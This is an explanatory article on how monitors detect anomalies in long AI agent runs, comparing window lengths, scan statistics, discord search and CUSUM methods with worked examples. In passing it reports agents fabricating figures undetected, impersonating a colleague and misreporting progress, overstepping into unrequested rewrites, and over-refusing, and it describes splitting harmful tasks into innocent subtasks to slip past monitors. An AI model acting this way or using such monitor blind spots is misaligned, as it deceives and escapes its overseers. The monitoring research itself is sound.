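# Detecting anomalies in long AI agent runs at several time scales

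## What a monitor of agent runs looks for

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It writes text, calls a tool such as a command line or a web browser, receives the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or uses up its budget. Each cycle of the loop is a step, and all the steps it takes on one task make up a run (papers often say "trajectory"). A monitor is a program that follows runs and raises an alarm when one appears to be going wrong.

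Monitors of agent runs use ideas from anomaly detection, the search for patterns in data that depart from normal behaviour. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the nineteenth century, and *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) surveys its uses in areas such as credit-card fraud, computer intrusion and medicine. Agent runs add a difficulty because a run may last hundreds of steps, and the problem may span a single command, a dozen repeats of the same error, or half the run.

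### What a run leaves behind

A run's transcript is its fullest readable record. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Each transcript contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' output. Most had between 100 and 800 messages. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure, writing a run as an instruction *I* followed by a triplet (*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ) for each step, which holds the agent's thought, its action and the resulting observation.

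A monitor can also work from numeric records of each step, which cover the tool the agent called, how long the call took, how much output it produced and whether it returned an error. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reduces each step to 43 numbers. Thirty-two encode the step's text, four summarise how uncertain the model was about its tokens (words or fragments of words), and seven describe the action, its timing, its output length and any error. Scoring a step from these numbers takes about 200 microseconds. Removing the uncertainty figures did not change the main detector's ability to rank runs, so the detector should work almost as well for an operator whose model provider does not supply them.

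Operators who have a model's weights, the parameters that define it, can also monitor its activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. Activations read in order form an activation stream, and a small classifier trained on them is called a probe. Customers who use a model through a company's interface normally get neither the weights nor the activations. Dubey built a monitor for those customers, but concedes that activations are better than step records when an operator can get them. A run also produces far more activations than steps. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which tests probes for properties such as the correctness of an agent's code, the coding runs had a median length of 36,000 tokens and a limit of 100 steps.

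The length of a run depends on what one counts. Runs in *Interlock* (2026) averaged 84,293 tokens but only about 28 model turns and 42 tool calls. Computer-use runs in *AgentHorizon* (2026) had a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358, and one coding session in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) exceeded 1,000 steps. Length can also be a sign of repeated failures, which can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In the UK AI Security Institute's collection, transcripts under 100 messages tended to be successes. A content-blind rule, which uses only the length of a run or the position of a step, can therefore appear to be a competent monitor.

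Nobody reads all of this material. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that automated monitors at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and that people review about 50. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) likewise reports that people review tens of internal coding agent runs a week. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work and relied on quick glances or the final output.

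Closer reading is possible but expensive. After a security incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, went through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the on-site work took six days instead of the planned two, and that the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. Dubey estimates that using a second language model to judge every step of every run costs more than running the agent.

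### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A monitor can compute an anomaly score, a number that measures how far a token, a step or a longer stretch of a run departs from normal runs. The consecutive tokens or steps that one score summarises are its window, which may cover one step, twenty steps or the whole run. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds it. Chandola and colleagues contrast scoring with methods that only label each case normal or anomalous. With scores, an analyst can rank the cases and inspect the top few, or move the threshold to suit the application.

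In Dubey's monitor, the score *s*ₜ at step *t* depends only on steps up to *t*, so the monitor can run while the agent is still working. It raises an alarm at the first step where *s*ₜ exceeds a threshold *θ*. To set *θ*, Dubey takes the highest score from each run in a batch of healthy runs and chooses a value that only a certain share of those runs, such as 5%, would exceed.

An alarm is most useful soon after the onset, the step at which a run begins to go wrong. Experimenters who inject a failure know its onset exactly, but someone has to judge the onset of a natural failure. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. The model placed the origin of the fault at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the origin and the visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. For 88 of these runs, human annotators had already marked a decisive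 step, the one whose correction would have averted the failure. The model placed the origin before that step in 37 of the 88. Two careful readings of one transcript can therefore give different onsets, and the same alarm can count as prompt or late depending on which onset is used.

Two rates describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of bad runs that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal runs that do. A monitor that raises alarms on 80 of 100 bad runs and 50 of 1,000 normal ones has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. (How many of its alarms point to real trouble depends also on how common bad runs are.)

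Researchers often report a third figure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a monitor with a respectable AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project, Dubey's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745, yet at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it detected 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random alarms at a 5% rate would have caught.

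### Learning from normal runs or from failures

A one-class monitor learns only from normal runs. Dubey's version learns to predict each step's numbers from the steps before it, and computes the score from the size of its errors. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 good runs to compress and rebuild sequences of steps, and to learn which sequences belong with which tasks. A run gets a high score if the network rebuilds it badly or if it fits its task poorly. Advani used synthetic anomalies to choose the threshold, so the design did not rely on normal runs alone.

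The alternative is to train a classifier on labelled failures. Liu and colleagues made these by taking a good run, corrupting one step, and having a language model continue from there. This gave them 63,484 runs, half of them anomalous, with the first error step known for each anomalous run. They then trained a four-billion-parameter language model to decide whether a run is anomalous and identify that step. Human reviewers checked 500 of the runs and agreed with the type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with the position of the error in 94.5%.

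A classifier trained on labelled failures learns to recognise only the kinds of failure that somebody collected or created. Chandola and colleagues observe that labels covering every type of anomalous behaviour are usually harder to obtain than labels for normal behaviour, and that new types of anomaly keep arising. The one-class monitor needs no labelled failures, but it depends heavily on its sample of normal runs. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on one open-weight model and applied it to another with the same tasks and tools, its AUROC fell to 0.527 and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model's healthy runs, its AUROC rose to 0.885.

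### Three kinds of anomaly

Chandola and colleagues divide anomalies into point, contextual and collective ones. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) uses nearly the same scheme but treats contextual anomalies as a type of point anomaly.

A point anomaly is a single item that stands out from the rest of the data, such as a card payment far larger than any the customer has made before. In an agent run, it might be a malformed tool call or a command to delete a file at a dangerous path.

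A contextual anomaly is an event that is unusual only in the context where it occurs. For a shopper who spends $1,000 every Christmas week, spending $1,000 in a week of July is suspicious. Advani gives an example from a telecom run about roaming charges and a phone upgrade, in which the agent searches for new applications to download. The step's own text and timing contain nothing unusual, so a monitor needs the task instruction, the neighbouring steps, or both as input to catch it.

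A collective anomaly is a group of items that are odd only together. Chandola and colleagues illustrate it with an electrocardiogram in which a low reading, ordinary in itself, persists for too long. A loop of failed retries is another example, since any one retry is reasonable. Wang and colleagues describe a third, in which an agent at a simulated software company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository is. The agent renames its own chat account "Alex Turner", sends the question to somebody else, and then reports for 81 turns that it is waiting for a reply. The run ends after 98 actions and 22 minutes with nothing done. Wang and colleagues find no single step in the run that resembles a familiar model error.

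People can also build collective anomalies on purpose. In *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, researchers split harmful tasks into subtasks that each looked innocent. GPT-4o, now an old model, refused about 50% of the whole tasks and about 10% of the split ones. Language models acting as monitors inferred the intent with up to 86% accuracy, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers mixed in unrelated harmless subtasks.

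These categories overlap, and they do not determine an anomaly's time scale, which is how long it takes to unfold. A contextual anomaly may last one step or ten, and a collective anomaly may span three steps or most of a run.

### Anomalous and harmful

An anomaly score measures how rare an event is, not how much damage it does, and many rare events in agent runs do none. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports that Sahoo and colleagues found a deficient process in 10.7% of passing coding runs, with blind retries, missing checks or disordered work. Liu and colleagues count redundant steps as anomalies even when the agent completes the task, because they waste resources. False alarms can also depend on the model's settings. At a high sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, Dubey's monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs, even though its baseline came from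 runs at the same temperature.

Harmful behavior that looks normal is the more serious problem for a monitor. In one of Dubey's runs, the agent invented a figure and the anomaly score stayed flat, because inventing a number involves the same tools, timing and style as reporting a true one. Dubey considers a wrong but plausible value undetectable in principle from step records. Detecting it requires comparison with an outside reference. Chandola and colleagues note that intruders and fraudsters also adapt their behavior until it looks normal. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the transcript contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the run failed. A score based on tool names and timings would miss that evidence, though a reader of the transcript could use it.

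Some faults are too common to be anomalies. In at least 30% of its attempts, one model in the UK AI Security Institute's tests refused to engage, filling transcripts of about 800 messages with variants of the same apology. A one-class monitor fitted on an unfiltered sample of that model's runs would have treated the refusals as normal. Somebody therefore has to check that the runs in the training set are normal, because frequency alone is a poor guide.

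### A run of 200 steps

Suppose a coding agent works for 200 steps. A monitor gives each step a raw score, subtracts the average score of steps in normal runs, and divides by the standard deviation of those steps' scores, so normal steps average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The run could go wrong in one of three ways, each on a different time scale. The agent could issue one destructive command, which scores 5. It could rerun a failing build for 16 steps with trivial edits, and those steps average 1.5. Or it could drift over 100 steps from fixing a bug into rewriting code that nobody asked it to touch, and those steps average 0.5.

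| Trouble | Steps affected | Average score | Sum of scores | Normal steps that score at least the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 1 | 5 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million |
| Loop of repeated errors | 16 | 1.5 | 24 | about 1 in 15 |
| Drift | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | about 3 in 10 |

The last column assumes that normal scores follow a bell curve. If they do, and if steps vary independently, an alarm threshold of 4 on single steps would catch the spike and raise a false alarm in fewer than one normal run in a hundred. It would catch only about one loop in ten and one drift in forty, mostly when an affected step happened to score unusually high. In real runs, neighbouring steps resemble each other, for example when a slow test suite delays several calls in a row, and extreme scores are more common than a bell curve predicts. The run length is realistic, since 83 of the runs in *AgentHorizon* had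 200 steps or more.

The drift has the largest total deviation of the three, but its individual steps are the least conspicuous. The share of that total a monitor can use depends on how many steps each score covers.

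## Choosing how long a stretch of the run to score

A score for one step uses only the evidence in that step. A monitor can gather more evidence by adding up the scores of consecutive steps, but each added step also adds random variation. The best stretch to score is the one with the most evidence relative to that variation.

### Matching the window to the anomaly

As in the 200-step example, we assume that normal steps score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and that steps vary independently. An anomaly raises the average score by *d* for *L* consecutive steps, and the monitor sums the scores in a window of *w* steps. The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum over a normal window has variance *w* and standard deviation √*w*. Dividing the sum by √*w* gives a standardised score with a standard deviation of 1 at every window length.

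At best, the window contains min(*w*, *L*) anomalous steps, the smaller of the two numbers, and each contributes *d*. The expected standardised score is therefore

*d* · min(*w*, *L*) / √*w*.

While the window is shorter than the anomaly, this equals *d*√*w* and grows with the window. Once the window is longer, it equals *dL*/√*w* and shrinks as the window grows, because the extra steps add only noise. It peaks at *d*√*L*, when *w* = *L*.

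| Trouble | Window of 1 step | Window of 16 steps | Window of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike (*d* = 5, *L* = 1) | 5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Loop (*d* = 1.5, *L* = 16) | 1.5 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Drift (*d* = 0.5, *L* = 100) | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |

With a threshold of 4, each anomaly's expected score exceeds the threshold only in the window that matches its length. The 100-step window reveals the drift but almost erases the spike. Park and Kang (2026) similarly argue in *PaAno* that neural networks that process long sequences at once can dilute the short-range patterns that many anomalies disturb. Their detector scores short, overlapping patches instead.

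A window's score varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1. A window with an expected score of 5 therefore exceeds 4 about 84% of the time, and one with an expected score of 6 does so about 98% of the time. Even with the right window, the monitor misses about one spike in six. A mismatched window occasionally detects an anomaly by chance. The loop's score exceeds 4 in a given 100-step window about 5% of the time. The drift has a 2% chance of exceeding 4 in any one 16-step window, but it spans six non-overlapping windows of that length, so the chance that at least one exceeds 4 is about 13%.

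A shorter window can also give an earlier alarm. The 100-step window needs 80 drifting steps before its expected score reaches 4, while a 64-step window needs only 64. An anomaly of height *d* needs at least (4/*d*)² steps to reach an expected score of 4, whatever the window length. The minimum is one step for the spike, eight for the loop and 64 for the drift.

### Doubling the window length

Nobody knows *L* in advance, but a monitor can use windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. The worst case is an anomaly √2 times as long as one window and 1/√2 times as long as the next. Both windows then reach 2^(−1/4), or 84%, of the best achievable score, so the loss is at most about 16%. In a 200-step run, eight windows from 1 to 128 steps cover anomalies up to about 180 steps long, and a score for the whole run so far covers longer ones. Quadrupling the window length each time would halve the number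 of windows but raise the worst-case loss to 29%.

A small drop in expected score can cause a larger drop in the chance of detection. In the 128-step window, the 100-step drift has an expected score of 4.4 instead of 5, and its chance of exceeding the threshold falls from 84% to 66%. Using more window lengths narrows that gap, but every extra window adds another chance of a false alarm.

### When neighbouring steps resemble each other

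These figures overstate how well long windows detect anomalies, because steps in real runs are not independent. Suppose the correlation between the scores of adjacent steps is 0.5 and halves with each further step of distance. The variance of a 16-step sum is then 44 instead of 16, and that of a 100-step sum is 296 instead of 100. With this larger variance, the loop's expected score drops from 6 to 3.6 and the drift's from 5 to 2.9, while the spike's stays at 5.

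A monitor that ignores the correlation and still divides by √*w* will raise too many alarms. About one in 100 normal 100-step windows would score above 4, instead of one in 30,000. The operator can correct this by measuring, for each window length, how much the sums vary across normal runs. This restores the threshold's intended false-alarm rate, but it can't recover the evidence lost to the correlation.

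Differences between whole runs are worse for slow drifts. A hard task or a slow machine may shift every score in a run by the same amount. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2 from run to run, the variance of a window's sum becomes *w* + 0.04*w*². The drift then scores 2.2 in the 100-step window, and even a drift that never ended could not score above 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in any window. The monitor could use the first steps of each run as that run's baseline, but a drift that began early would then count as normal. (The 0.5 and the 0.2 are illustrative. An operator has to measure both on normal runs of the agent in question.)

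### Ways to cut a run into windows

Windows of the same length can still differ in where they start and how they weight their steps. For the 16-step loop, with independent steps again, the choice has these effects:

| Windows | Numbers stored | Steps from the start of the loop until the expected score reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint, 16 steps each | 2 (a sum and a count) | 11 to 21, or never |
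| Overlapping, with a 16-step window ending at every step | 16 | 11 |
| Moving average with a decay rate matched to 16 steps | 1 | 9 |
| Cut at subtasks, checked at every step | 2 | 8 if the loop opens the subtask, 16 if it follows 20 normal steps |

Disjoint windows cover steps 1 to 16, 17 to 32 and so on, and produce a score only when they end. A loop rarely starts where a window does. For 5 of the 16 possible starting positions, neither of the two windows the loop touches contains the 11 loop steps needed for a score of 4.

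Overlapping windows avoid this problem. *An Experimental Evaluation of Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four-point windows that advance by two points, so the first window covers points 1 to 4 and the second covers points 3 to 6. If a window of *w* steps advances by *s* steps, at least one window always contains a share of 1 − *s*/(2*w*) or more of an anomaly that is *w* steps long. That share is half for disjoint windows and three quarters for windows that overlap by half.

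For sums of step scores, overlapping windows add almost no computation. The monitor keeps a running total and subtracts the total from *w* steps earlier, so 128 stored totals are enough for all eight doubling windows. Overlap adds more computation when a model has to process each window afresh, as when a language model reads part of a transcript. Coulaud, Akbarinia and Masseglia (2026), in *Disjoint or Overlapping?*, studied detectors that reconstruct each window of a series and use the reconstruction error as the score. On 350 series, overlapping windows improved every model, by up to 28% on average, and sometimes changed which model performed best. Starting a window at every point takes *w* times as much computation as using disjoint windows. Their result does not apply directly to live monitoring, because they averaged the errors from all windows that contain a point, including windows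 that end after it. A live monitor would have to wait up to *w* − 1 steps for the same score.

A moving average with decay gradually reduces the weight of old steps instead of dropping them at a cutoff. At each step it replaces its value *m* with (1 − *α*)*m* + *αx*, where *x* is the new score and *α* sets how quickly old steps fade. If *α* = 2/(*w* + 1), its noise settles to the same level as that of a plain average over *w* steps. For *w* = 16, the loop peaks at 5.2 instead of the plain average's 6, but it crosses the threshold two steps earlier because recent steps have the most weight. For the same reason, a spike scores 2.4 instead of 1.25. An operator can keep several averages with different decay rates by storing one number for each.

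Scoring windows can end at natural boundaries, such as the end of a subtask, so nobody has to guess their length. This works well if a problem stays within one subtask. However, an agent stuck in a loop may never finish its subtask, so the monitor must update the score at every step. Drift across many subtasks is also hard to detect because it adds only a little to each score. Someone could exploit this by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, since each part would get its own window.

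The step to which a monitor assigns a window's score also affects how people read an alarm. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, point out that detectors may assign the score to the start, middle or end of the window, and that a correct alarm can therefore appear to fall just outside the labelled anomaly. A live monitor can only assign the score to the latest step, so when a 100-step window raises an alarm, the anomaly may have started 80 steps earlier.

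A detector can be fitted once or keep learning while data arrive. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 methods fitted once, on an initial batch, with ten that update themselves. Across 180 real series, the fixed methods were on average 64% more accurate, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, and still 47% more accurate with half the initial batch. On series with only point anomalies, the best four methods of each kind did not differ significantly. Parrino and colleagues suggest that most self-updating methods are designed to detect isolated points and so miss long anomalies. None of the series came from AI agents, but the result still favours a fixed model with a well-chosen window. A model that keeps learning during an agent run may also come to treat a slow drift as normal.

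### Discords and the matrix profile

Adding up scores works only if single steps already have meaningful scores. Another family of methods compares stretches of a series with each other. A discord is the stretch of a given length that is farthest from its nearest neighbour, the most similar stretch elsewhere in the series. Overlapping stretches don't count as neighbours, since any stretch closely resembles itself shifted by one step. The matrix profile lists the distance from every stretch to its nearest neighbour, and its highest value marks the discord. Finding a discord requires only the data and a chosen length, without training or labels.

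Two features of the method make it awkward for agent runs. First, most versions rescale each stretch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before they compute distances, so only its shape counts, not its level. *Anomaly Detection on IT Operation Series via Online Matrix Profile* (2021) shows an abnormal stretch of server data that gets a low value because rescaling removes the change in size that made it abnormal. The loop and the drift in the 200-step example are also changes of level, so rescaling would hide most of what sets them apart. PaAno rescales its patches in the same way.

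Repeated anomalies are also difficult to detect. If an anomaly occurs twice, each occurrence is the other's nearest neighbour and both look ordinary, which researchers call the "twin freak" problem. A loop of failed retries has this problem. One remedy is to measure the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour instead of the first. Yeh (2026), in *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, tried several values of *k* on tuning data, and the best were between 5 and 15. For series with many variables, Yeh also sorts the distances by variable before choosing neighbours, because an anomaly in a few variables can disappear in an average over all of them. The same risk applies to a step record with dozens of numbers. Yeh sets the window length from the strongest repeating period in the data, which suits heartbeats better than an agent's irregular work.

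The standard matrix profile needs the complete series, so it can only be used to review a run after it ends. The left matrix profile can be used live because it compares each stretch only with earlier ones. *Matrix Profile XXIV* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces DAMP, a fast algorithm for it. For each new stretch, DAMP searches backwards through the most recent data, doubling the amount it searches each time, until it finds a neighbour close enough to rule the stretch out as the largest discord so far. It processed up to 300,000 readings per second on an ordinary desktop computer. It also flags the first occurrence of a repeated anomaly, since no similar stretch has appeared yet. Lu and colleagues call a method "effectively online" if its delay is too short to affect what people can do about the alarm. A delay of two steps would rarely matter for a drift, but it could be too long for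 a command that deletes a database.

DAMP still needs one fixed length and a warm-up period before its first score, and a single agent run has little history to compare against. In a 200-step run, every other 100-step stretch overlaps the one that starts at step 50. A monitor can avoid this problem by comparing new stretches with a fixed library of stretches from normal runs. PaAno takes a similar approach. It trains a small network to turn patches of normal data into vectors, stores a representative set of them, and scores new patches by their distance to the closest stored vectors. The library also solves the twin problem, as long as it contains no failed loops.

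### Searching every length with MERLIN

The result of a discord search can depend heavily on the chosen length. *MERLIN*, by Nakamura, Imamura and colleagues, shows this with temperature readings from a simulated plant under a simulated cyber-attack. Stretches of 2,000 readings gave one clear peak at the attack, but stretches of 1,000 gave many spurious peaks and stretches of 4,000 gave a blurred result. The paper's algorithm, also called MERLIN, finds the discord of every length in a range that the user sets.

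MERLIN is fast because it gives an older algorithm, DRAG, a good estimate of the distance between the discord and its nearest neighbour. DRAG needs this estimate, *r*, to be slightly below the true distance. It then discards nearly all candidates early, and its running time grows with the length of the series times the length of the stretch. If *r* is much too low, the running time can grow with the square of the series length. If *r* is too high, DRAG finds nothing and has to be run again with a lower *r*. In one example, where the true distance was 10.27, DRAG took 1.48 seconds with *r* = 10.25 and almost a hundred times as long with *r* = 1.

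Nakamura and colleagues noticed that discord distances change little from one length to the next, so MERLIN uses the distances it has already found to choose *r* for later lengths. At the shortest length, it sets *r* to the largest possible distance, 2√*L*, and halves it until DRAG succeeds. After the first five lengths, it sets *r* to the average of the last five discord distances minus two standard deviations, and lowers it further if DRAG fails. On series of 65,536 random-walk values, MERLIN was about 21 times faster per length than running DRAG with a fresh guess each time.

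The argument for searching many lengths relies mostly on examples. MERLIN searched hourly counts of pedestrians on a Melbourne street and found a disturbance from a flash-mob dance that had blocked traffic for about ten minutes. Earlier searches of these counts had looked for anomalies lasting days or weeks. *Matrix Profile Goes MAD* (2020) also computes exact discords for every length in a range, and argues that a search at one fixed length easily misses events of other durations. *High-performance Time Series Anomaly Discovery on Graphics Processors* (2023) adapts MERLIN's search to graphics processors.

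MERLIN needs the whole series, so Zhang and colleagues class it as a batch method. It also fails on constant stretches, because rescaling them divides by zero. An agent that receives the same error at every step can produce a constant stretch, which a monitor would have to flag with a separate rule. MERLIN's speed matters little for step scores, because a 200-step run has fewer than 20,000 pairs of stretches of any given length. It would matter for activations, where a 36,000-token run has about 650 million pairs.

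### Scan statistics

A scan statistic computes the standardised score for every possible stretch of a series, dividing the sum of the values by the square root of the stretch's length, and takes the maximum. A 200-step run has 20,100 such stretches. The highest-scoring stretch also estimates where the trouble began and ended, which a single alarm from a fixed window does not.

Noise produces a higher maximum score among short stretches than among long ones. Walther and Perry (2020), in *Calibrating the scan statistic*, explain that a series of *n* values contains about *n*/*w* separate stretches of length *w*, and that the highest score noise produces among them is close to √(2 log(*n*/*w*)). For 200 steps, this is about 3.3 for single steps, 2.2 for stretches of 16 and 1.2 for stretches of 100. A single threshold for all lengths has to be high enough for single steps, which makes it higher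 than necessary for long stretches.

An established correction subtracts √(2 log(*en*/*w*)) from each score, where *e* is about 2.718, so that long stretches need less evidence. Walther and Perry found that it costs too much sensitivity to short anomalies, and proposed a milder penalty that gives up a little at the longest lengths. They simulated series of 10,000 values and looked for the smallest shift that each version detects 80% of the time, with a false alarm in 10% of normal series. Their results translate into these shifts, in standard deviations:

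| Length of the anomaly | One threshold | Established penalty | Milder penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The milder penalty keeps the sensitivity to spikes and recovers some of the sensitivity to long anomalies that a single threshold loses. These gains are small compared with the loss from a badly mismatched window, which can reduce the drift's score from 5 to 0.5 in the 200-step example.

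The simulations assume independent, normally distributed noise, and agent scores have neither property. *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025) notes that the established penalty and its thresholds are valid only for normally distributed noise. One known remedy is to exclude very short stretches, because sums over many steps are closer to normally distributed. A monitor that did this would need a separate rule for short spikes. Another method from Walther and Perry, the blocked scan, groups lengths within a factor of two of each other and sets a threshold for each group by simulating data without anomalies. This method does not require normally distributed noise, and an operator with enough anomaly-free runs could use those instead of simulations.

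Scoring every stretch takes time that grows with the square of the series length, but a good approximation needs to score far fewer stretches. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) describes a scheme that groups stretches by length, in powers of two, and restricts the start and end points of longer stretches to a coarser grid. By its formula, stretches of 64 to 127 steps in a 200-step run could start and end only at every 31st step. *Exact Asymptotics for the Scan Statistic and Fast Alternatives* (2014) shows that a sparse scan of this kind can run in nearly linear time without losing statistical power on very large data sets.

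The full scan is for finished runs. During a run, only stretches that end at the current step can contain new evidence, so the monitor can get most of the full scan's benefit by checking the eight doubling windows at each step. CUSUM, a running sum that resets to zero whenever it turns negative, covers every starting point with a single stored number, but the operator has to decide beforehand how large a deviation to allow.

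## Adding up small deviations over many steps

A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up deviations without a fixed window. E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control. The charts that Walter Shewhart had published in 1931 compare each measurement with fixed limits and discard any deviation inside them. Page's method keeps the small deviations. At each step, the monitor computes

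*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*),

starting from *S*₀ = 0, and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ reaches a threshold *h*. Here *z*ₜ is the standardised score of step *t*. The allowance *k* is the score a step must exceed to increase the sum. With *k* = 0.25, for example, the scores 0.3, −0.5, 1.5, 1.0 and 2.0 give sums of 0.05, 0, 1.25, 2.0 and 3.75.

In a normal run, the allowance keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. The reset at zero prevents a long uneventful stretch from building up a negative balance that later deviations would first have to cancel.

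The reset also removes the need to choose a window length. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) shows that the recursion gives the same result as summing the evidence from every possible starting point to the current step and taking the largest total. The highest-scoring stretch begins at the step after the last reset, so that step is also an estimate of the onset.

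### The 200-step example with a CUSUM

In the 200-step example, with *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 12, the drift averages 0.5, so it adds 0.25 per step and reaches the threshold of 12 after about 48 steps. The loop of repeated errors averages 1.5, so it adds 1.25 per step and reaches the threshold after about 10. The spike scores 5 and adds only 4.75, so the monitor misses it unless the sum was already at least 7.25. An operator who wants to catch single destructive commands therefore needs a separate threshold for individual steps.

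These figures ignore random variation. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund includes it. If scores are independent and normally distributed with mean *d*, the average number of steps to an alarm is about

(e^(−2*μb*) + 2*μb* − 1) / (2*μ*²), where *μ* = *d* − *k* and *b* = *h* + 1.166.

For normal steps, *d* = 0 and the formula gives one false alarm about every 5,700 steps. About 3% of normal 200-step runs and 15% of normal 1,000-step runs would trigger a false alarm. The average delay in detecting the drift works out to 45 steps, slightly less than 48, and the monitor catches more than 90% of drifts before they end.

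| *k* | *h* | Average steps between false alarms | Average steps to detect the drift | Average steps to detect the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 740 | 29 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 5,700 | 45 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 43,000 | 61 | 13 |
| 0.75 | 4.7 | 5,900 | 119 | 7 |

### Delay against false alarms

In the first three rows of the table, each increase of 4 in *h* makes false alarms seven or eight times rarer and delays detection of the drift by 16 steps. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the opposite error of making a detector "trigger-happy" in order to detect a change quickly.

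The last row shows the effect of *k*. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends setting *k* to half the shift the operator wants to detect. This rule comes from the likelihood ratio, which divides how probable a score is after the shift by how probable it was before. If normally distributed scores shift from a mean of 0 to a mean of *d*, the logarithm of that ratio for a score *z* is *d*(*z* − *d*/2). Dividing by *d* leaves *z* − *d*/2, which is what a CUSUM with *k* = *d*/2 adds at each step. A *k* of 0.25 therefore suits the drift, and 0.75 suits the loop.

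With *k* = 0.75, the loop triggers an alarm three steps sooner at about the same false-alarm rate, but during the drift the sum now loses 0.25 per step on average. It reaches the threshold only through a chance series of high scores, which takes longer on average than the drift lasts. *Many Steps into One* (2026) points out that analyses of CUSUMs with the wrong settings usually assume the sum still rises after the change. That assumption fails when an operator sets *k* too high for a slow problem, and the method then loses most of its value.

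No choice of settings avoids the trade-off between false alarms and delay. Lorden proved in 1971 that if false alarms are on average *γ* steps apart, the shortest achievable worst-case delay grows in proportion to log(*γ*)/*I*, where *I* is the average evidence per step after the change. For normally distributed scores, *I* = *d*²/2, so a deviation half as large takes four times as long to detect. Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about 18 steps for the drift and two for the loop, if *k* is chosen to suit each.

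### Compared with a moving average

A moving average with decay can be almost as fast as the CUSUM. One matched to 100 steps, with a threshold of 3, raises false alarms about as rarely as the CUSUM with *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 12. Ignoring random variation, it detects the drift after 46 steps and the loop after 12, but it also misses the spike. With a moving average matched to 16 steps, the drift's expected score levels off at 2, below the threshold.

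The two methods differ more when a run has gone unusually well before the trouble starts. If the 100-step moving average is two standard deviations below zero when the drift begins, it takes about 63 steps to detect the drift instead of 46. The CUSUM can't be below zero, so it still takes about 48. Lorden's measure of delay assumes whatever history before the change would delay detection most. As Tartakovsky and colleagues recount, George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no procedure with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter delay than the CUSUM by this measure. The proof requires independent scores and known distributions before and after the change.

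*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies a CUSUM to the steps of a language model's written reasoning to detect when the model moves from an uncertain phase to a confident one. Monitoring an agent's run is harder because the operator seldom knows what the scores will look like after something goes wrong.

### A CUSUM for agent runs

Dubey ran the most detailed test of the method on agents, using a monitor that predicts each step from the ones before it. The predictor is an echo-state network, a recurrent neural network with fixed random connections in which only the final linear layer is trained. Training takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 for a conventional recurrent network. To score a step, the monitor divides each prediction error by its usual size in healthy runs, squares the result, and keeps the largest value. It then averages these largest values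 across several networks to get the step's surprise score.

The monitor then standardises the surprise and adds it to a cumulative sum (CUSUM). It keeps separate sums for the text, uncertainty and action figures because a change confined to the four uncertainty figures would almost vanish in an average over all 43. The highest of the three sums is the anomaly score. In simulations, this arrangement contributed more to detection than the choice of predictor did, and a conventional recurrent network with the same three sums outperformed the echo-state network.

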